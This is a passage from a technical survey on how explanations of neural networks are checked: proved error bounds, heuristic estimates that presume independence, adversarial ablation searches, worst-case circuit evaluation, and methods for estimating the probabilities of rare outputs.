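Here ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and k is one of a few frequencies the network has learned. The result is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron supplies one rectangle under the curve, so the sum over neurons approximates the area. The neuron's weights set the rectangle's width and position.

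The error in this approximation has a simple worst-case limit. The ReLU is the sum of a linear part, which can be handled separately, and an absolute-value part, whose curve never has a slope steeper than 2. The curve therefore differs from the top of a rectangle by at most twice the horizontal distance from the point where the neuron evaluates it. Adding up these limits takes one pass over the 512 neurons and gives a bound that holds for all values of a, b and c.

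| Frequency | Actual error, relative to the integral | Proved limit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

A limit of 1 or more would be vacuous, because it would allow an error as large as the integral itself. All four limits are below 1, but they are about 11 to 16 times the actual error. They also apply to the MLP layer's output rather than the network's accuracy.

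Yip and colleagues attribute the gap to their incomplete understanding of the integration. The sum counts some of the area twice where rectangles overlap and misses some where there are spaces between them. The errors from an overlap and a neighbouring space partly cancel, but they don't know how to calculate this with little computation, so the proof assumes that all the errors point the same way. The cancellation may well have a regular cause, since the neurons' positions are spread fairly evenly around the circle. If so, a better account of the spacing would tighten the bound, an improvement we couldn't expect for the shuffled matrices.

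Their explanation did improve on a cruder bound. Of 151 models with different random starting points, 100 fitted the explanation well enough for them to calculate the errors, giving 358 combinations of model and frequency. In 295 of these, all the actual errors were below 0.1, and the median bound was 0.40, compared with 0.85 for a naive bound that doesn't use the integral.

### Errors carried through several layers

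All of these networks have a single layer, and the difficulty grows with depth. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) sets out a way to construct a proof automatically for a network with several layers. It uses a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the activations at many layers of a model as combinations of features from one shared list. The proof tracks the difference between the model's real activations and the crosscoder's description:

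error after layer l ≤ K × (error after layer l − 1) + new error at layer l.

K is the layer's Lipschitz constant, the most the layer can magnify a difference in its input. Suppose K is 2 at every layer and each layer adds a new error of 0.1. After ten layers the new errors total 1, but the bound is 0.1 × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 102. The bound assumes that every layer magnifies the previous error as much as it can, the same assumption that made the product of the four singular values too large.

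The researchers tested the method on small language models trained to write simple stories. They found useful bounds within a single MLP layer but none for a whole model, and they say the error terms from current crosscoders are too large. Part of the problem is that several features usually influence each neuron. The proof calculates the strongest feature's effect and treats the rest as error, but in an ordinary crosscoder that feature supplies only 30% of the total influence on an average neuron.

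They then changed the description so that less was left over. Adding a penalty to the crosscoder's training raised the strongest feature's share to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction accuracy, and to 80% with about 20% more reconstruction error. But at the 80% setting, putting the reconstructed activations back into the second layer preserved only half as much of the model's performance as with an ordinary crosscoder, so the smaller remainder came with a worse match to the model. The researchers expect that other ways of dividing up the error, and accounting for how features interact, could eventually give a useful bound, though probably with a longer proof.

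### Estimating as if the errors were independent

Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case guarantees with typical-case ones based on heuristic arguments. The idea comes from Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. They worked at the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation that also funded the proofs about the largest-of-four models. Their starting point is that people often need an estimate of something they can't calculate or prove. If nothing is known about how two quantities X and Y are related, they propose using

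E[XY] ≈ E[X] × E[Y],

which would be exact if X and Y were uncorrelated. They call this the presumption of independence. It is only a default, and anyone who finds a connection between X and Y can use it to revise the estimate. The case for it is that some estimate is better than none, and that without further information there is no reason to guess a positive correlation rather than a negative one.

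The main example is counting twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random whole number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If the primality of x and x + 2 were independent, both would be prime with probability about 1/ln² N, giving about N/ln² N pairs. But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Together with the other known corrections, this raises the estimate by about 30%. No one has proved that the corrected estimate is right, or even that there are infinitely many twin primes.

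The same method fails for pairs of primes that differ by 1. It predicts infinitely many of them, with probability 1, unless it accounts for the fact that one of the two numbers must be even. The only such pair is 2 and 3. Christiano and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. One is ordinary chance, such as a stretch of numbers that happens to contain few twin primes. The other is the possibility that someone will find an overlooked connection, which the probabilities in a heuristic estimate don't include.

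For the 100 errors at the start of this section, the presumption means setting the correlation between every pair to zero, which gives a standard deviation of 1. This resembles causal scrubbing, which also removes every correlation that the hypothesis doesn't name. But causal scrubbing measures the result on sampled inputs, while a heuristic estimate calculates it from the network's weights. Christiano and colleagues stress that their approach differs from running experiments, because it gives a reason to expect a result.

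The error table for the largest-of-four model shows how much the presumption of randomness can matter. If the entries of the leftover matrices are independent with an average of zero, each multiplication reduces the typical Frobenius norm of the product by a factor of √32 compared with the worst case. Three multiplications reduce the worst-case figure of 1,932 by a factor of about 181, to 10.7, which is only about 11% below the true value of about 12. This estimate uses the same four norms that gave the useless bound of 2,732.

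### From a rule of thumb to a method

Nobody has fully formalized this kind of reasoning, but Christiano and colleagues describe what a formal version would look like. Their "heuristic estimator" is a program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. Each new argument can change the guess, but the program always gives one, whereas a proof checker gives no answer until it receives a valid proof.

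In "Formalizing the Presumption of Independence", Christiano, Neyman and Xu list six properties that a good estimator should have. It should estimate a constant as that constant, and a sum as the sum of the estimates of its terms. It should respect proofs, so that if someone proves that a quantity can't be negative, the estimate can't be negative either. Irrelevant arguments shouldn't change the estimate, and neither should repeating or reordering arguments. It should also presume that quantities are independent when no argument suggests a connection. They knew of no estimator with all six properties.

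The midpoint between the highest and lowest provable values of a remainder is not a sensible estimate of its typical value. Suppose A and B are each either 0 or 1, and nothing else about them is provable. The provable range of A × B is 0 to 1, so the midpoint is ½, whereas treating A and B as independent coin flips gives ¼. The midpoint rule also gives ½ for each of the other three combinations of A and B, so the four estimates add up to 2, when they should add up to 1 because exactly one combination must occur.

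*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), by Eric Neyman, explores some of these requirements for circuits made of simple logical operations. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes the further requirement that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. For example, if estimates of the largest row difference that assume independence were usually too low in trained networks, an estimator with evidence of this should already have raised its estimates.

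It also discusses a no-coincidence principle, according to which every mathematical expression has a heuristic argument that adequately explains it. This matters for the dispute over loose bounds because, if the principle is right, there should be an explanation for why a network's errors stay small even when there is no short proof that they do. The explanation might be that the errors have no relevant correlations, which a heuristic estimator could accept by default but a proof checker could not.

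### Correlations that training creates

The main objection to treating a network's errors as random is that training adjusts all of its weights together and rewards relationships between its matrices. The examples from Christiano and colleagues include the twin primes, which no such process produced, and SHA-256, a function for scrambling data whose designers wanted its outputs to look random. Success in cases like these is weak evidence that the presumption will work for trained networks.

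Even a modest correlation can matter when there are many errors. If every pair among the 100 errors has a correlation of 0.25, the standard deviation of their total rises from 1 to about 5. The margin of 5 is then only one standard deviation, so the chance of failure is no longer negligible. A weak correlation shared by all the errors increases the total's standard deviation more than a strong correlation among a few, and it is hard to notice when examining the errors one pair at a time.

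In the largest-of-four model, training seems to have created a small correlation. Random leftovers gave an average row difference of 1.31, about 30% below the true 1.85. This underestimate does no harm here because both figures are much smaller than the step of 7 between neighbouring numbers. The independence estimate was also far closer to the true value than any of the bounds that take little compute. However, this is one table in one small network, and the randomised test measures the error table as a whole, not the rare combinations of inputs on which an error might matter most.

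The presumption can be revised, so a defender can reply that anyone who finds such a correlation should add it to the estimate. But then the estimate depends on who looks for correlations and which ones they report. Christiano and colleagues accept that a valid argument can sometimes make an estimate worse, and they leave open whether any estimator can accept good arguments without also accepting spurious ones. A developer could reach a reassuring estimate using only correct arguments, by reporting only the correlations that make a network look safer. A proved bound doesn't have this weakness, because leaving something out of a valid proof can only weaken the guarantee.

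## Searching for the most damaging ablation

Adversarial ablation uses an optimiser to search for the most damaging replacement for the unexplained part of a network, instead of drawing random values for it or proving a bound on its worst case. The search takes far less work than a proof and can find damage that random draws would almost never cause, but it may miss the worst case. Similarly, a developer can make a network look safe by reporting only the reassuring correlations among its unexplained errors, but this is harder if someone else is looking for the rest.

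### An opponent who adds to the hypothesis

Redwood Research had hoped causal scrubbing could check explanations the way programs such as Lean and Coq check mathematical proofs, but false hypotheses can pass because some swaps raise the score. To fix this, Redwood proposed letting an opponent add to the hypothesis by naming other parts of the network, or other correlations, that matter. If an addition changes the score considerably, the hypothesis has left out something important.

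The additions work through an operation called a join. A causal scrubbing hypothesis amounts to a rule about which swaps of activations it permits, and the join of two hypotheses permits a swap only if both of them do. The joined hypothesis therefore preserves every correlation that either one names. The opponent can expose several false hypotheses that pass causal scrubbing on its own:

- If a hypothesis names only the main head and leaves out the helper and inhibitory heads, the opponent adds the inhibitory head, and the margin drops from the correct 2 to 1.
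- If a hypothesis credits a model that can't compute a hash with correct answers in hard mode, the opponent adds that the mode matters. Hard inputs then swap only with hard inputs, and the score falls from about 2.6 to the model's real 0.25.
- If a hypothesis lets two parts of a network take their shared noise from different inputs, the opponent requires both to use the same input, and the squared error goes back up from 2 to 4.

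The opponent can also catch errors that cancel between inputs. In an example from Scheurer and colleagues, a program returns the first of two bits, and the correct label is their XOR. Under the false hypothesis that the program returns the second bit, swapping the first bit at random gives a loss of 0.50, the same as the real program's. Adding to the hypothesis that the first bit matters on every input leaves the loss at 0.50. But the opponent can add this only for inputs whose second bit is 0, where the program is always right. Those inputs then keep their correct answers while the others still get random ones, and the loss falls to 0.25. The opponent can't change the loss under the true hypothesis, that the program returns its first bit, because no permitted swap changes the output.

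Redwood Research left several problems unsolved. A hypothesis can rest on a rewritten graph of the network, and if the opponent's graph is incompatible with the original one, the two can't be joined. The team called this a pretty bad problem because such rewriting is important in practice, and noted that the Alignment Research Center had worked on much the same problem without solving it. The scheme also doesn't reward explanations for being specific. A hypothesis that permits no swaps explains nothing, yet no addition can change its score. Redwood Research suggested limiting how much a hypothesis may reduce the randomness of the scrubbed inputs. It also expected that people wouldn't understand the explanations this process produced, though AI systems or other programs might be able to use them.

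### Cutting the weights into pieces

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) used an automatic adversary in training the explanation itself. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, divides up a network's weights, whereas most methods for finding circuits divide up its activations. They studied a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, trained on a large collection of text called the Pile.

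They write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces plus a leftover:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ.

Each piece is a rank-one matrix, which measures how strongly the incoming activation points in the direction v and outputs the direction u scaled by that amount. Adding the leftover Δ makes the sum exactly equal to the original matrix. The team split 24 matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 do anything. On average, 205 of them matter at any one token position.

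A second network decides which pieces matter. It reads the first network's activations and gives every piece, at every token position, a causal importance g between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 must stay in place, and anyone may remove some or all of a piece with g = 0. The team multiplies each piece by a mask

m = g + (1 − g) × r, where r can be anything from 0 to 1.

If g is 0.4, the mask can take any value from 0.4 to 1. The leftover Δ always has g = 0. On a given input, the unexplained remainder is Δ plus whatever the masks can remove from the pieces.

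The explanation passes only if the network's predictions stay about the same for every possible choice of r. Removing all the unimportant pieces together would be a much weaker test. Suppose two pieces contribute +3 and −3 to the logit of some word. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so both could count as unimportant under the weaker test. The stricter test also includes removing only one, which shifts the logit by 3, so both count as important.

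Nobody can run the network with every combination of masks, so the team has to sample. Their previous method, stochastic parameter decomposition (2025), drew each r at random between 0 and 1. The new method also does this, but adds gradient ascent. It calculates how a small change in each r would affect the KL divergence between the masked network's predictions and the original's, moves every r in the direction that increases the divergence, clips the values to between 0 and 1, and repeats. Training then adjusts the pieces and the importance network to reduce the damage, with penalties that keep the g values small. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes the search as a stress test of both the pieces and the choice of which ones matter.

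### What random masks missed

Random draws cover the possible masks unevenly. With 38,912 independent values of r, their average almost always lies within half a percentage point of 0.5. A random draw will almost never remove nearly all of the unimportant weight at once, or nearly all of the pieces that push in one direction.

Bushnaq and colleagues found that language model decompositions trained without an adversary had masks that made predictions worse than random ones, a problem they had not noticed in earlier toy models. A control run that differed only in having the adversary switched off also did much worse when r was small, meaning that little of the unimportant weight remained.

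The full method does reasonably well on average. The original model's loss on held-out text is 2.71, and using all the pieces without Δ raises it only to 2.72. With random masks the loss is 2.84, which the original model reached after about 27% of its training. Keeping only the pieces with g above 0 gives a loss of 2.94, which the original model reached after about 12%.

A longer search gives much worse results. The adversary ran on a batch of 128 sequences of 512 tokens and had to use the same r for a given piece across the whole batch.

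| Steps of gradient ascent | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that spread its probability evenly over all 50,277 tokens would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so after 160 steps the masked network does worse than uniform guessing. Setting all the weight matrices to zero gives a divergence of about 67. The divergence was still rising between 160 and 320 steps, so the worst case may be well above 40.2. The team concludes that the decomposition is somewhat robust to about 20 steps and clearly not robust to 160 or more, and suspects that much greater robustness is possible.

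Training against many kinds of ablation did help outside the adversary's own test. The team compared the parameter pieces with imitations of the MLP layers, which they had also trained to preserve the model's predictions. Some of these imitations received the original model's activations during training. They added as little as 0.18 to the loss when tested the same way, but 2.9 to 3.5 when each received activations already distorted by the imitations before it. The parameter pieces added between 0.32 and 0.42 in both cases.

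### Six pieces or a hundred and fifty

The adversary also changes what a circuit looks like. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for a small set of pieces that accounts for this prediction, once without sampled masks and once with both random and adversarial masks.

| Circuit for "her" | Probability with masks equal to g | With random masks | With adversarial masks |
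|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pieces, found without sampled masks | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 pieces, found with random and adversarial masks | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

Four of the six pieces carry the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost", and the other two respond to the verb and favour an object pronoun. The six match the strongest pieces in the larger circuit almost exactly, and they also predict "her" after "The lady lost". But just four steps of gradient ascent on the rest of the network destroyed the prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the six pieces can make "her" likely but can't suppress the other routes through the network that lead to different words. A search using only random masks found 14 pieces, which failed the adversarial test just as badly.

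Their announcement post, also called *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, argues that this casts some doubt on most other methods for finding circuits, which use random replacements or remove as much as they can. The doubt is fair if a circuit is meant to include everything that matters to the prediction, but the six pieces do meet the weaker standard of being enough to produce the word when the rest is absent.

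A weakness of the comparison is that the 150-piece circuit gives "her" a probability of 1.000, further from the original model's 0.586 than the six pieces are. The paper itself treats it as a further sign of unfaithfulness that circuits found without an adversary often do much better on the task than the original model. Both searches rewarded a high probability for "her" rather than a match with the original, so neither circuit reproduces the model's uncertainty.

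The adversary was also weaker here than it could have been. On a single prompt, it could have fitted its masks to accidental details, so the team let it control only the pieces that the importance network had already marked as relevant to that prompt. All other pieces received random masks.

### How much robustness to ask for

Bushnaq and colleagues defend the strict test with a hypothetical decomposition that explains nothing. For every input x in the dataset, it has a component with weights θₓ, chosen to give exactly the original model's output on x and labelled as mattering only on x. One more component, labelled as never mattering, equals the original weights minus all the others. The components add up to the original weights, and on every input a single component reproduces the output exactly. But the decomposition is only a lookup table of the dataset, and building it doesn't require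 looking inside the network.

The lookup table will pass a test that removes every unimportant component at once. It will fail a test that allows any combination of them to be removed, because some of the other entries would remain and corrupt the answer. This doesn't show that an adversary is necessary, because random masks would also leave fractions of the other entries in place. Nothing makes those fractions cancel, so the output would almost certainly change. The lookup table is an argument against removing everything together, which random masks already avoid.

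Their argument about combining explanations is a better reason to search for the most damaging ablation. Suppose the pieces in a set S₁ explain the output on one input, and those in S₂ explain it on another. The two explanations can be merged only if the network with the pieces of both sets still works on each input, so the pieces in S₂ must do no harm on the first input and those in S₁ must do no harm on the second. Repeated merging would turn explanations of single predictions into explanations of whole behaviours, and eventually of the model.

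Merging tests a very particular mask, with the pieces of both sets fully present and everything else removed. Editing a model does too. For example, someone who wants to erase its knowledge of biology might remove 100 pieces that matter only in that context. If r is random for each piece, the chance that it falls below 0.1 for all 100 is one in 10¹⁰⁰, so random sampling can't reach such masks, but an optimiser can. A researcher could also test the merged sets directly. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest a similar approach for future work, focusing the adversary on combinations of pieces that matter for other inputs in the same batch. They say it is unclear whether their present decomposition is robust enough for merging.

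They also argue that a decomposition can be good without surviving every possible mask. A network can contain more circuits than neurons if only a few circuits are active at a time. The inactive circuits share neurons with the active ones, but the interference they add stays small because it has no consistent direction.

Suppose there are 100 inactive circuits, each adding +0.1 or −0.1 at random. They mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 1. An adversary can raise the total to about 5 by removing the roughly 50 negative ones. With 10,000 circuits, the typical total is about 10, and the adversary can raise it to about 500. The network barely uses any of these circuits, but the strict test would count them as important. Structureless errors loosen worst-case proofs in the same way.

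To avoid this, Bushnaq and colleagues make the adversary use the same r for a piece across a whole batch when they evaluate a decomposition. If the interference changes sign from one input to the next, a mask that exploits it on one input won't work on another. In the example with 100 circuits, a single mask for 128 inputs with independent signs could raise the average total by only about 0.35, compared with 5 for a mask chosen for one input. A shared mask would still expose a flaw that affects many inputs in the same way.

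The toy case is convincing, but it does little to justify dismissing the result of 40.2. The adversary in that test already had to share its masks across 128 sequences, which was meant to stop it from exploiting accidental noise. It still had tens of thousands of values to adjust, so it may have overfit to that batch to some extent. Applying the same masks to a new batch would help distinguish overfitting from a systematic flaw, because only damage from a systematic flaw would carry over.

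The test may also be too strict because the adversary can remove one of two pieces that always work together as a single mechanism. The team groups related pieces only after training and doesn't know whether this matters much in practice.

They have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. They suggest considering which ablations people would realistically perform when studying or editing the model, and on which inputs. The decomposition is good enough if those ablations are unlikely to cause trouble, and failures on a few inputs may be tolerable. They accept that a short description that omits the inactive circuits is then only mostly faithful. This standard is sensible for an editor who can check the edited model afterwards. It is weaker for someone who wants to know that the omitted parts can never matter, because judging which ablations are realistic and unlikely to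 cause trouble relies again on typical cases, which the adversary was meant to replace.

### What a search can show

Let H be the greatest harm that any permitted ablation can do. A search returns the harm of one particular ablation, which can't exceed H. A proof with pessimal ablation gives a limit that H can't exceed. Therefore

harm found by a search ≤ H ≤ harm allowed by a proof.

Suppose an explanation holds as long as H is below 4. If a search finds an ablation with a harm of 5, the explanation fails, and further testing can't change that. If the search finds only 1.5, H could still be 1.5 or 50, so the explanation might hold or fail. A proof that H is at most 3 would show that the explanation holds, but a proof that H is at most 10 would leave the question open.

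For the language model, the search found a harm of 0.83 after 20 steps and about 48 times as much after 320, with the same network and the same pieces. More steps brought the result closer to the worst case here, but no number of steps makes it an upper limit.

Gradient ascent can also stop too early. The two pieces that contribute +3 and −3, both with g = 0, have a total of 3(r₁ − r₂), so the squared error is 9(r₁ − r₂)². If both values of r start at ½, the error and its slope are both 0, and the search never moves, even though setting r₁ to 1 and r₂ to 0 gives an error of 9. A random starting point avoids this problem, but with thousands of pieces there may be other starting points where the search gets stuck that nobody has recognised.

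To save computation, Bushnaq and colleagues keep one set of adversarial values throughout training and update it three times per batch. They warn that training might trap this adversary at a poor point, where it finds only masks that do little damage, even though others would do a lot, so they start a new search for each batch during evaluation. A low adversarial loss during training is therefore weaker evidence than a low loss against a new adversary, preferably one that uses a different search method.

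All of these searches look for harmful ablations while the inputs remain ordinary text. In symbols, the evaluation looks for

the largest value, over r, of E[L(x, r)], with x drawn from D,

where L is the KL divergence on input x. An adversary over inputs instead keeps the ablation fixed and looks for the x that makes L largest, as researchers do when they test circuits on their worst inputs. Neither search can replace the other. Suppose a piece matters on only one input in a billion, and the importance network wrongly gives it g = 0 there. The batch of 128 sequences will almost certainly not include that input, so removing the piece does no harm in the test, and the adversary won't find the mistake however long it runs.

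The two kinds of search also find different kinds of failure. The real network always runs with every piece in place (r = 1 throughout). A damaging mask therefore shows that the explanation omits something, or that an edit to the weights could go wrong, but it doesn't show that the unedited network will ever make a mistake. A damaging input causes an actual failure in the full network, which a user could trigger.

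## What tests with typical activations show about rare inputs

Most tests of explanations replace the unexplained parts of the network with typical values and average the results over a sample. They don't search for damaging inputs or prove that there are none. A good average still limits how often the explanation can go wrong.

### From an average to a share of the inputs

Suppose a researcher measures the KL divergence between the full network's prediction and the explained part's prediction on each input, and the average is 0.01. Then the divergence can exceed 1 on at most 1% of inputs. If it exceeded 1 on more than that, those inputs alone would push the average above 0.01, and no other input could bring it back down, because KL divergence is never negative. This is Markov's inequality:

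share of inputs with divergence above t ≤ average divergence ÷ t.

The limit is weak. An average of 0.01 could come from a divergence of 0.01 on every input, or from a divergence of 20 on one input in 2,000 and 0 on the rest. If the network is nearly certain of its answer, a divergence of 20 means the explained part gives that answer a probability of about two in a billion. To guarantee that the divergence exceeds 1 on fewer than one input in a million, the average would have to be below 0.000001. The inequality also requires the true average over the input distribution D, and a sample that misses the worst inputs gives an average that is too low.

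Causal scrubbing doesn't support even this argument, because it compares the average performance of the real and scrubbed networks, not their predictions on each input. Suppose each network is right on 90% of inputs. Their averages match, but they may be wrong on different inputs, so one could be right and the other wrong on as many as 20% of inputs, the sum of their error rates. If both are right on 99.99% of inputs, they differ on at most 0.02%, so cancellation in the averages matters less when both networks are very accurate.

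Few scrubbed networks do that well. In Redwood Research's parenthesis checker, a wrong answer has a loss of at least 0.69, because the network assigned the right answer a probability of one half or less. The real network's average loss was 0.0003, so by Markov's inequality it was wrong on at most about 0.04% of strings. Under the hypothesis that scored 88%, the scrubbed network's loss was about 0.52, so the same inequality allows wrong answers in up to 74% of runs.

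Redwood Research chose to compare averages to avoid having to explain noise. Otherwise, even a randomly initialised network, which does nothing interesting, would need a detailed account of its outputs. Averaging the size of the gap on each input makes Markov's inequality apply again, but a network with a lot of harmless noise will score badly on that measure.

### What a test with no failures rules out

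Many researchers will be more interested in how often something goes wrong than in an average. If failures occur at a rate p, the chance that n random inputs contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So a researcher who tests n inputs and sees no failure can say with 95% confidence that

failure rate < 3 ÷ n.

The 95% means that if the rate were 3/n or higher, a test on n inputs would come out clean at most one time in twenty. A clean test on 10,000 inputs gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the rate. A bound of one in a million takes 3 million inputs, and one in a billion takes 3 billion.

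An explanation doesn't improve on this limit when the evidence for it comes from the same kind of test. Suppose the explained part gives the right answer on every possible input, and it agrees with the full network on all n test inputs. Every mistake by the network would be a disagreement, so the limit of 3/n on the disagreement rate also applies to the network's error rate. But testing the unmodified network on those n inputs and finding no mistakes would have given the same limit without an explanation.

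The limit also applies only to inputs drawn from D. If a new distribution makes each input at most k times as likely as D does, the failure rate can rise by at most a factor of k, so the limit becomes 3k/n. This may still be useful for a mild shift. But in the largest-of-four task, switching from all numbers to only the numbers 0 to 6 makes each remaining sequence about 7,000 times as likely. A clean test on 10,000 uniformly random sequences then gives a limit of 210%, which is uninformative because no failure rate can exceed 100%. Someone who deliberately picks one bad input makes k as large as it can be.

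### A fault on one input in a million

Suppose a network chooses between two answers, and its explained part favours the right one by 5 logits on every input. The remainder r contributes 0, except on one input in a million, the trigger, where it favours the wrong answer by 20 logits. The network's margin for the right answer is therefore 5 on ordinary inputs and −15 on the trigger. The proposed explanation is that only the explained part matters.

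| Version of the network | Margin on ordinary inputs | Margin on the trigger | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 5 | −15 | 99.9999% |
| Remainder at its mean | 4.99998 | 4.99998 | 100% |
| Remainder resampled | 5, except −15 in one run in a million | 5, except −15 in one run in a million | 99.9999% |

Mean ablation hides the fault. It replaces r with its average, 20 millionths of a logit, which is too small to change any answer. If the researcher computes the mean from a sample without the trigger, the average is exactly 0. The ablated network gets every input right, including the trigger, and its accuracy differs from the real network's by 0.0001 percentage points.

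Resampling gives an even better match. One run in a million draws its value of r from the trigger, and that run almost certainly has an ordinary input, which the network then gets wrong. When the trigger is the input, r almost always comes from an ordinary input, so the network gets it right. The chance that the trigger is both the input and the source of r is one in a trillion. Because the explained part contributes 5 everywhere, the number of mistakes and the average loss are the same as in the unmodified network, and the hypothesis recovers 100% of the performance. A larger test would not reveal a difference, since the two averages are equal over the whole distribution.

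Comparing predictions input by input would show the fault, but only in about two runs per million. The divergence is about 5 in the run where the trigger is the input and about 15 in the run where it supplies r. These two runs raise the average divergence to about 0.00002.

A researcher who tests 100,000 inputs has about a 9.5% chance of including a trigger. Resampling draws a second input for each run, which raises the chance to about 18%, counting triggers that appear as either the tested input or the source of the replacement. If the trigger supplies r, the researcher sees the network fail badly on an ordinary input and can trace the replacement back to its source. This helps only if the researcher looks at individual runs, because a single mistake in 100,000 barely changes the average.

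The dataset also limits these tests, because every swap must come from it. Redwood Research gives the example of a text with a certain first name at three specific positions and a certain last name at three others, which probably occurs only once in a collection of web text. If the test data contain no trigger, no swap can introduce the trigger's activation. Generating new inputs with the required property would solve the problem, but someone must first know what that property is.

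### Three published circuits on their worst prompts

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, drops the average and looks at the prompts on which a circuit diverges most from its network. The three circuits they tested all came from earlier papers:

- The IOI circuit is the hand-made one that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small.
- The greater-than circuit, also in GPT-2 small, completes sentences like "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year.
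- The docstring circuit, in a four-layer transformer without MLP layers, predicts the next parameter in the written description of a Python function.

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso replaced everything outside each circuit with its activations on a second prompt of the same kind and measured the KL divergence from the full network. For the main test, they paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 replacement prompts, for a million pairs. The two prompts in a pair could differ in any detail that the template allows, such as the place and the object in an IOI sentence. They also sampled a million pairs matched more closely, as the researchers who found the circuits had done.

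| Circuit | Replacement prompts | Average divergence | 99th percentile | Worst of a million pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Any | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| IOI | Matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | Any | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Docstring | Matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | Any | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Greater-than | Matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The average divergence is a poor predictor of the worst case. With matched prompts, the IOI circuit's average is less than half the docstring circuit's, but their worst divergences are similar. The worst IOI pair is about 15 standard deviations above the average. Markov's inequality gives only a loose bound here. With an average of 0.59, it allows up to 24% of pairs to exceed 2.49, but only 1% did.

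The prompts behind the worst results look ordinary. In one, Stephen and Jacob are at a house and Jacob gives a necklace to someone. The network predicts "Stephen", while the circuit confidently predicts "Jacob". Many of the worst IOI prompts involve a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the network outside the circuit become active when romantic objects appear. But four of the ten worst unmatched pairs involve a basketball. The two researchers think the circuit could do very badly on objects other than the eight in the template.

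Some of the damage comes from the replacement rather than the prompt. Seven of the ten worst unmatched docstring pairs share one replacement prompt, for a function with a parameter called "file". In all seven, the circuit predicts "file", a word the original function does not contain. This is the spoofing Li and Janson describe, in which a resampled activation inserts false information. These failures are still a fair objection to the claim that nothing outside the circuit matters, but they don't show that the docstring prompts themselves are unusual.

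The greater-than circuit did best. It fails when the sentence has a late year, such as 1694, and the replacement has an early one, such as 1601, because the late year allows few completions and the early year allows nearly all of them. Even in the ten worst unmatched pairs, the circuit's most likely answer was the same as the network's.

The network itself handles all of these prompts well, so this evidence shows that the circuits are incomplete, not that the network fails. The prompts were also sampled at random, although the evaluation has "adversarial" in its name. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculated how many samples are needed to reliably bound a percentile. The largest of 59 independent samples is above the true 95th percentile with 95% probability, which agrees with the rule above, since 3/59 is about 5%. A value slightly below the largest can give a tighter bound. Using a sample's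 99.5th percentile to bound the true 99th requires 1,049 samples for 95% confidence.

None of these figures limits the largest possible divergence. The million unmatched pairs reuse the same 1,000 prompts, so they are not independent. If they count as only 1,000 samples, the researchers can be about 92% confident that the measured 96th percentile is above the true 95th. A kind of prompt that occurs once in a million would have a 0.1% chance of being among the 1,000. The researchers suggest building the worst-case measure into automatic circuit searches, which might also produce circuits that do better on average.

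### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

If an output occurs once in a billion inputs, a test of 65,000 inputs will almost certainly not produce it, so the estimated probability will be 0. The estimate would also be 0 if the true probability were one in a trillion. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate such probabilities more accurately without a proof.

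"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested transformers with one, two and four layers on eight input distributions, including strings of random hexadecimal characters and jumbled English words. In each distribution, every token is independent of the others. The task was to estimate the probability that a particular token would be the network's top choice. The true probabilities came from running each network on 2³² random inputs (about 4.3 billion). The test used up to 256 tokens per distribution, with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was allowed about 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs of the network.

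One family of methods, importance sampling, draws inputs from a new distribution q in which the rare output is more common, and multiplies each success by p(x)/q(x), the ratio of the input's original probability to its new one. For the one-in-a-million trigger, suppose q produces the trigger half the time. Each trigger then counts for 0.000001/0.5, or 0.000002, and since half the draws are triggers, the average is 0.000001, the correct probability. The hard part is finding a suitable q. One method raises the probability of each token according to how much it seems to increase the target's logit. The other takes a random walk through possible prompts, changing one token at a time, using a procedure adapted from one for finding prompts that defeat a language model's safety training.

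The other family extrapolates from activations, without having to find an input that causes the output. A simple version fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, then calculates how often that gap would close. A better version, quadratic logit decomposition, records 65,536 activations just before the network's last matrix and splits each one into a part along a chosen direction and the rest. Wu and Hilton then treat the two parts as independent, in line with the presumption of independence, and combine every first part with every second part. This gives about 4.3 billion artificial activations, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the target.

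The table below gives a typical factor by which an estimate was too high or too low, converted from the average squared errors that Wu and Hilton measured on a logarithmic scale.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Normal distribution | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Importance sampling, tokens independent | 4 | 6 | 7 |
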